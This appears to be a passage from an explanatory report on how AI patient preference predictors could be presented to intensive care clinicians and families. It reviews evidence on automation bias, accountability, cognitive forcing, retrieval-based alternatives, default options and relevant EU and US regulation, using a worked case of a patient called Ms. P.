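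Professional pilots responded differently in *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues), where imposing accountability had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same link among students. This link may not be causal, because careful people might both feel accountable and check their instruments. Pilots already answer for their flying, so being held accountable by an experimenter may add little, and the same could be true of intensive care doctors. Relatives, who have rarely had to explain a medical decision to anyone, might respond more like the students.

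A later experiment used a tool about as accurate as a preference predictor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify enemies in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among those who had to account for their performance.

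Accountability can reduce bias, have no effect or make matters worse, depending on the conditions, according to a review by Lerner and Philip Tetlock (Lerner, 2003). Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, summarizes their earlier finding that it usually helps most when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, and do not know what their audience thinks. People who know the audience's opinion can move toward it. A doctor who must justify her decision to a committee that has read the prediction knows what will please the committee. She would have more reason to think if she had to explain the decision to an ethics consultant who had not seen the prediction. Wilkins also cites an experiment by Tetlock in which accountable people gave less weight to the first information they received, which suggests that accountability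 may reduce anchoring.

Evidence on judging people by results is less useful here because Ms. P's doctor, unlike a forecaster, will never find out whether the decision was right. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a tournament to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Accountable forecasters did better than the rest, and those judged on accuracy improved more than those judged only on their methods. A hospital can judge Ms. P's doctor only on how she decided, which was the less effective kind of accountability in the tournament.

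### Blame for a system nobody in the room controls

The hope of being less answerable may also be mistaken. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a pattern in accidents involving automated systems that she called the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organizations behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators received much of the blame although, as Cummings notes, the instrument panels had overwhelmed them with confusing and misleading information.

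A wrong prediction about Ms. P could have many causes. The company might have trained the model badly, the hospital might have bought it based on a single accuracy figure, or a resident might have entered her brain injury as moderate when it was severe. Only the doctor and the children were at the meeting, and they were the least able to discover the error. The doctor signed the order and could be held legally responsible for it. The daughter may never face legal action, but her sister could blame her for years for letting a computer decide.

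Defensive deference and the crumple zone can therefore occur in the same case. A doctor follows the prediction to avoid blame, then gets blamed anyway because the hospital's policy describes the tool as advisory. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* questions whether "advisory" is accurate when automation bias is common and nobody knows how to remove it reliably. Its example is a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who follows her department's guideline and uses its new AI system to assess a patient with chest pain. No-fault compensation would pay injured patients without requiring proof that a doctor like her was negligent, which would be fairer to the doctor and probably to the patients. It would not help Ms. P much, because an assessor could not distinguish the harm of treatment she would have refused from the effects of her illness.

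Dividing responsibility within the hospital looks more useful. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care*, written for Australian hospitals, leaves clinical responsibility with the treating doctor, but a hospital that officially adopts a system takes on growing responsibility for validation, training and oversight. Under this arrangement, Ms. P's doctor would be responsible for talking to the children, and the hospital for ensuring that the predictor was fit to use on patients like Ms. P.

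### A policy that humans remain responsible

Earp and colleagues propose a policy under which the medical team and the relatives remain responsible. This is worth having because it would stop a hospital from blaming the software when someone complains, and it would make clear to the daughter that she may disagree. But the policy would still have to specify what the team and the relatives are each responsible for.

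The larger weakness is that people can be responsible for a decision without having thought about it. Suppose the doctor reads the prediction, the children nod, and everyone signs, but nobody asks about the neighbor on dialysis. The policy has still worked as written, because the hospital knows whose decision it was if anyone complains. The accountability experiments suggest that naming the responsible person changes little unless she also expects to explain how she reached the decision.

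In a commentary on the P4, Riddle argued that a tool meant to avoid human errors, such as poor reasoning under stress, can do so only if clinicians are removed from the decision. Earp and colleagues rightly call this a false dichotomy, because a P4 could still add something useful to a decision that clinicians make. But Riddle has identified a real problem, because the more time a doctor spends checking and questioning the prediction, the less time the tool saves, and staff on a busy unit will be tempted to skip the checking.

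The policy also assumes that there are relatives to share the responsibility. Earp and colleagues think a P4 might be most valuable to patients without relatives, and accept that these patients need additional safeguards. If a prediction about such a patient is wrong, the doctor who followed it may be the only person able to question it.

Some of the unease about shifting responsibility would remain even with a perfect predictor. On one view, relatives should not offload the contemplation of death, because children owe it to their mother to think about what her life has been and whether it should end. A prediction could let them skip this. The argument is strongest if a family uses the prediction to end the conversation early. It is weaker as an objection to knowing what the patient wanted, since a family whose mother left a clear directive can still sit with her and think about her death.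 Relief from guessing might even leave Ms. P's children more time for that. Some relatives will find such contemplation unbearable after a week in intensive care, and it would be hard to tell them that they owe it.

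## Ways to present a prediction as one input

People who propose preference predictors usually describe the prediction as one input among several. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, for example, it should contribute to the decision but not settle it alone. Very different practices fit that description. One hospital could print "80 percent likely to want dialysis" at the top of Ms. P's chart, open the family meeting with it and start dialysis unless somebody objected. Another could keep the prediction in a closed file until each of her children had written down what they remembered. The practical meaning of "one input" depends on who sees the prediction, when and in what form they see it, what happens if nobody speaks up, and how a family can decline it.

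### Who sees the prediction

Few bioethicists object to showing clinicians a prediction, but they disagree about showing it to relatives. Ferrario, Floeckler and Biller-Andorno (2023), in *Ethics of the algorithmic prediction of goal of care preferences*, would give both groups access, "with due explanations and as desired." Tretter and Samhammer (2023), in *For the sake of multifacetedness*, would keep relatives away from such systems.

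They argue that relatives are needed to supply the sides of a person that the data miss. Ms. P may have been cheerful with her friends, stoical with her doctors and frank only with her elder daughter, but data tend to give a fairly clear-cut picture of a person, and AI systems handle ambiguity poorly. A daughter who sees the prediction may lose confidence in her own judgment and simply follow it, adding nothing to what the algorithm already had. The other camp also acknowledges the risk that she will defer in this way.

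The earlier arithmetic supports this concern, because a match between the daughter and the predictor is strong evidence only if she reached her answer independently. But never showing her the prediction creates other problems. She could not respond to it by pointing out that her mother left the church 30 years ago. The doctor would know the prediction and might unintentionally question the daughter harder than the son. If the daughter's answer differed from the prediction, the doctor would have to tell her about it, ignore it, or act on it without her knowledge. The hospital would also be withholding evidence about Ms. P's wishes from the daughter while asking her to state them.

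Showing the prediction later would achieve much of what Tretter and Samhammer want. The patient's children would give their own accounts before seeing it. The doctor leading the meeting could also wait to see it, while an ethics consultant keeps the result. Nobody appears to have tested either arrangement with families.

The right arrangement may also differ between wards. In *Patient preference predictors revisited*, Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) criticize designers for treating predictors as more sophisticated advance directives that produce a few general preferences regardless of the setting, the time available and the people involved. They think this is why no hospital has adopted a predictor in the 18 years since the original proposal. That explanation is probably too simple, since nobody has finished and validated a P4 that a hospital could adopt. But timing does matter. Ms.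 P's doctors may need an answer about dialysis within a day, while a tracheostomy can often wait long enough for the children to look for letters and talk to staff separately. If her potassium reaches a dangerous level overnight and no relative answers the phone, the doctor on duty may be the only person who sees the prediction.

### Before or after people record their own view

Asking for the children's accounts first is an example of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. Before AI, doctors used such methods, including checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and a rule to consider an alternative.

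Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on 199 online participants. Each participant looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but on a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrates, an error rate close to the Swiss prototype's 29 percent. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, click a button to see it, or first give their own answer, which they could then revise.

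| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of participants who got the ingredient right despite wrong advice, but those with forcing still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have lowered accuracy on the meals the AI got right. A rough calculation from these figures puts it at about 67 percent with forcing and 72 percent without. People who reject more wrong advice also seem to reject some good advice.

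Answering first did not clearly beat waiting or clicking, although with six groups the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Unlike a 30-second wait, answering first gives Ms. P's family a record of what each child thought before the prediction could influence them, a benefit the meal experiment could not measure.

Users accept forcing designs less readily. Participants found them more complex than designs that showed the suggestion at once, and the less people trusted and liked a system, the better they tended to do when it was wrong. Forcing also helped some people more than others. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, it raised the share who got both steps right despite wrong advice from 2 to 11 percent. Among the rest, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be chance, although both groups became better at spotting the ingredient. A daughter who has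 spent a week at the bedside may have little energy for such work, even if she usually enjoys it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, cautions that too much disruption can also add mental load and lower performance or trust.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Some had to record provisional findings before they saw the tool's, while the others saw the tool's findings first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rated it less useful. Answering first did not lengthen the task, contrary to what the researchers expected. But when radiologists who answered first disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

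That last result is worrying for preference prediction. When Ms. P's daughter and the algorithm disagree, the main benefit is that someone might look for more evidence. But if the daughter has already written "she would refuse", she may feel that she has to defend her answer instead. Buçinca and colleagues also cite evidence that unrequested advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts a person's first idea. Since the daughter can add a memory more easily than she can take back a conclusion, it might help to ask her first what her mother said and did, and only later what she thinks her mother would want.

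Whether people see advice before or after forming their own view may matter less when the advice is much more accurate than they are. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians diagnostic cases and a language model that offered its opinion either before or after theirs. Clinicians scored 85 percent when the model went first and 82 percent when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 75 percent with conventional resources, and the model alone scored 90 percent. No preference predictor has nearly that large a lead over relatives, so a family has less to gain from hearing the prediction early.

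Recording the daughter's view first probably won't make her guess more accurate either. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports in its literature review that giving surrogates information about the prognosis and guided exercises on the patient's values has not improved their predictions. Recording her view first still keeps her answer separate from the algorithm's, which is useful for other reasons. Extra steps can also harm families. The same review cites a trial in which palliative care specialists led information and support meetings for families of patients with chronic critical illness. The meetings did not reduce anxiety or depression and may have increased symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

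### What the prediction looks like

A PPP would naturally produce a probability. "80 percent likely to want dialysis" sounds like a measurement of Ms. P, whereas "of 100 people like your mother who answered our survey, about 80 said they would want dialysis" shows her children where the number comes from and makes it easier for them to say that she would have been one of the other 20. A P4's prediction would not come from a group of survey respondents like this, so its developers would have to find another way to explain any percentage it gave.

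A hospital could show a range, such as 55 to 90 percent, or show no prediction when the data are thin. In the earlier example of typical and unusual patients, the predictor was right in only 43 percent of its disagreements about the unusual ones. If the patients with thin data were the unusual ones, withholding their predictions would remove the cases in which deference does the most harm. Developers would first have to show, with volunteers, that they can tell typical patients from unusual ones.

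Displaying the system's uncertainty is a weaker measure, with mixed evidence. In the follow-up trial of planted errors, physicians did better with traffic-light warnings about each recommendation. In the meal experiment, a note about the AI's confidence, shown only when that confidence was low, made no significant difference.

Marchegiani argues that a P4 is either unnecessary or unhelpful. She proposes replacing it with a Patient Preference Retriever, which would search a patient's messages, posts and records and show what the patient wrote instead of making a prediction. The software would split these texts into passages and convert each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a clinician asks a question, a language model would rewrite it as two opposing statements, such as "I want to be kept alive with severe brain damage" and "I do not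 want to be kept alive with severe brain damage". The software would find the passages closest to each statement, and a language model would then arrange them in two lists with dates, sources and links to the originals.

Marchegiani gives sample output for Alice, the unconscious crash victim in her paper. The list against life support includes an email to her sister from 2021 about not wanting to live on machines, a 2019 group chat about her fear of a coma, and her registration as an organ donor. The list in favor includes a message to her partner, "I don't want to leave my children alone," a Facebook comment about a woman who recovered from paralysis, and an email to a new colleague that mentions her faith.

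Every item is something Alice wrote or did, and a relative can follow the link to see whether she was joking. Checking a paragraph that a P4 composed is much harder. The dates are also useful, because a statement from 2019 deserves less weight than one from last month. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life preferences were stable but about 30 percent changed theirs unpredictably.

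Selecting the quotations can still steer the family. A person or model has classified registering as an organ donor as evidence against life support, although a donor may want every possible treatment first. Alice's email about her faith is listed as evidence for life support, although it doesn't mention treatment. The number of items can also mislead. If the software returns the three closest passages for each side, a patient who wrote 40 messages against machines and three in favor will look evenly divided. A fine-tuned P4 has the opposite problem, because it would tend to repeat whatever the patient said most often.

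The search could go wrong without anyone noticing. Software of this kind often gives similar numbers to a sentence and its negation, because they share a subject and nearly all their words, so a passage could end up in the wrong list. A reader would probably notice a misplaced passage, but she could not tell if the search had missed one. Marchegiani accepts that the search may miss passages and suggests warning users. A hospital could also show how many passages the software found on each side and let relatives run their own searches.

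Quotations may move people more than numbers do. Alice's children would read that she did not want to leave them alone, and that statement might outweigh the other five items, whatever it implies about ventilators. Marchegiani thinks a family should see conflicting evidence when it exists, and that hiding it behind a single answer creates false certainty. She does not claim that the lists will make the decision easier. Her view is reasonable, but a tired family might hand the lists to the doctor and ask what they add up to, and the doctor's summary would then become the prediction.

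Privacy is the retriever's clearest disadvantage. It could show Ms. P's children an affair or a friend's confession word for word, while a P4 might reveal these only indirectly. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first, though this person would also be choosing what the family sees. Nobody has tested the retriever, and Marchegiani says that a P4's accuracy should be measured against it as well as against relatives. If the P4 were much more accurate, she would have to weigh that accuracy against the retriever's transparency.

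### Soft default or advisory evidence

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* raises the soft default as one possible use of a PPP. Clinicians would tell the surrogate what the tool predicts and suggest treating the patient accordingly unless she objects. This would give the discussion an evidence-based starting point and ease the burden on an unsure surrogate, while a confident one could still choose differently.

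How well it works to make the prediction the default depends on what the surrogate knows. Suppose the predictor is right 70.6 percent of the time and the team always follows it unless the surrogate objects. A nephew who could only guess would be right half the time, so his silence makes the outcome about 21 points more likely to match the patient's wishes. If a daughter who is right 85 percent of the time stays silent, a match becomes about 14 points less likely. For a typical surrogate, the difference is under three points either way. The default therefore helps families who know little and harms those who know a lot but find it hard to object. A hospital can't tell these families apart unless it asks what they know before it names a plan.

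The default also hides how strong the prediction is, because 55 percent and 95 percent would both lead to the same suggestion. A hospital could require, say, 85 percent before proposing a plan on this basis. It might set a higher bar for withholding treatment than for starting it, because Ms. P may die if doctors wrongly withhold dialysis, whereas if they wrongly start it, they can stop a few days later, though she will have gone through treatment she would have refused.

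The surrogates interviewed for that study did not try out a default. The best reason to expect a default to affect families is Halpern and colleagues' experiment, in which the option already ticked on a form influenced seriously ill patients' choices. That influence is as much a reason to be cautious about defaults as to use them.

Alternatively, clinicians can treat the prediction as advisory evidence, alongside an old letter or a conversation that a neighbor remembers, and wait to make a plan until the surrogate has spoken. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues doubt that calling the tool an adjunct would be enough. It might also help to list the prediction in the chart below the relatives' accounts, with its sources and error rate, and to have the doctor write down which other evidence supports the plan. If there is none, as with a patient who has no relatives, the doctor should record that,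 so everyone knows the prediction is deciding the matter.

### How a family can decline

Earp and colleagues want use of the P4 to be optional, but how much that option means depends on when the hospital offers it. If the nurses have already read "80 percent" in the chart, the patient's daughter can refuse to look, but she may be the only person at the meeting who doesn't know the prediction. The hospital would have to ask her before running the predictor, preferably through someone who has no view about whether the patient should have dialysis.

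Families might also want to exclude some of the tool's data sources. Earp and colleagues think that patients should say in advance which kinds of data a P4 may use, and that hospitals should respect an objection to social media. Ms. P's children could ask for a prediction made without her Facebook posts. They should have to choose before they see a result, since a family that could remove sources afterwards might keep removing them until the prediction suited them.

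The patient may have had her own view on whether to use a predictor. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* raises the possibility of recording that preference in advance directives, alongside treatment preferences. If Ms. P had asked for a predictor, her daughter's refusal to use one would be harder to defend under substituted judgment.

The small studies of perceived pressure that Earp and colleagues propose could also test how the wording of an offer affects whether families see a prediction. Researchers could ask half the families, "Would you like to see a prediction?" and tell the other half, "We will show you a prediction unless you would rather not." If 30 percent of the first group and 85 percent of the second saw it, much of the apparent demand in the second group would come from the wording.

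### What the law says about overreliance

Legislators and regulators have begun to address automation bias in their rules. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Those people must also be able to disregard the output or decide not to use the system.

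These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It is unclear whether regulators would class a preference predictor as a medical device, or as high-risk on other grounds.

US law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she need not "rely primarily" on it. In its 2022 guidance on the exemption, the Food and Drug Administration described automation bias as the "propensity of humans to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system". In January 2026 the agency relaxed its guidance on some software that offers a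 single recommendation, but guidance cannot change the statute. A retriever that links to Ms. P's own messages would probably meet the review condition more easily than a P4, since a doctor cannot trace a fine-tuned model's answer to its sources.

Neither set of rules gives much help to Ms. P's daughter. Article 14 is about the people a hospital assigns to oversight, and the American exemption covers software for health professionals, so a tool that gave its prediction directly to relatives would not qualify. Article 14 also focuses mainly on awareness. Training did not stop planted errors from misleading the physicians in Pakistan, so a rule requiring only awareness would probably protect patients less than one specifying when people see the output.

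### Ms. P's case under three protocols

Suppose Ms. P's predictor gives an 80 percent chance that she would want dialysis. Her elder daughter remembers what Ms. P said about a neighbor on dialysis, and her younger daughter partly remembers it. Her son wants to go ahead with dialysis but recalls no specific remark. The hospital has a day to decide.

**Prediction first.** The doctor opens the meeting with the 80 percent figure. As in the earlier account, the elder daughter gives way, the younger one says nothing about the neighbor, and the chart records that the family agreed. This takes perhaps 20 minutes. The doctor could still ask everyone, including the son, why Ms. P might say no. That resembles the question Mussweiler and colleagues used to reduce anchoring, and it might lead the younger daughter to mention the neighbor. But the sisters would be answering after hearing the number.

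**The family's views come first.** A nurse talks to each child alone. She asks what their mother said or did that bears on dialysis, what they would want in her place, and only then what they think their mother would choose. The elder daughter describes the remark about the neighbor, and the younger one says there was "something about a neighbor." The son says he would want dialysis himself. The doctor reads the nurse's notes before opening the prediction.

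She now has a specific memory with some support from a second person, and a reason to suspect that the son is projecting. The support is weaker than it looks, since the sisters may have talked about the neighbor at the bedside. Suppose the remark is three times as likely from someone who would refuse dialysis as from someone who would accept it. A predictor with 70.6 percent accuracy multiplies the odds of acceptance by 2.40, and the remark divides them by 3. If acceptance and refusal were equally likely at the start and the son's view adds no evidence, the chance that Ms. P would want dialysis is about 44 percent.

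Nobody knows what she would want, so the doctor can turn to her best interests. The meeting that began with the prediction had the same facts available but ended with a confident yes. Presenting the prediction later takes perhaps an hour of a nurse's time and puts some strain on three tired people. Giving her answer may also have made the elder daughter more attached to it, as seems to have happened with the veterinary radiologists.

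**Retrieved evidence only.** The system shows things Ms. P wrote, without a percentage. The retriever finds a message about how glad she was to have gone through with her hip operation, some cheerful posts from three years ago, and a complaint to a friend about a night in the hospital. Her children can see that the posts are old and remember that she liked to look happy in front of her friends. They can also ask whether her feelings about a hip operation, from which she expected to recover, are relevant to dialysis after brain damage.

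The remark about the neighbor is missing because Ms. P made it aloud in her kitchen. A search of written records favors what she happened to write down, and unless somebody asks the sisters for their own memories, the lists may look complete. The family also gets no help weighing the evidence, so the meeting could end in the same disagreement it started with. If the nurse had spoken to the children first, the retriever would have given them something to compare with their memories, and nobody would have had to give reasons for discounting a percentage. Combining that conversation with the retriever might protect the family best, but it would take the longest, and nobody has tried it.

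### The proposals compared

The table lists the main proposals, the kind of influence each is meant to reduce, and the evidence so far. Unlike the others, the soft default uses influence to help unsure relatives.

| Proposal | Influence it targets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians and relatives both see the prediction, as in *Ethics of the algorithmic prediction of goal of care preferences* | Clinicians steering the family with information it cannot question | Ethical argument; 24 of 26 interviewed surrogates wanted surrogates to decide whether to use a PPP |
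| Relatives do not see it (Tretter and Samhammer) | Relatives conforming to the prediction | Ethical argument; no test with families |
| People record their own view first | Anchoring, and agreement that only looks independent | Less overreliance in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, for forcing designs as a group; less agreement with both right and wrong advice among veterinary radiologists |
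| No prediction when data are thin | Deference to weak predictions | Calculation only; no test with preference predictors |
| Retrieved quotations (Marchegiani) | Fluent explanations and false certainty | Design and invented example; no test |
| Soft default, from *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* | Burden on unsure relatives | Defaults influenced patients' own choices; no test with surrogates |
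| Advisory status | Treating the prediction as decisive | Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues doubt that the label is enough; no test |
| Optional use with counseling (Earp and colleagues) | Pressure to use the tool or defer to it | Proposed studies of perceived pressure; no results yet |
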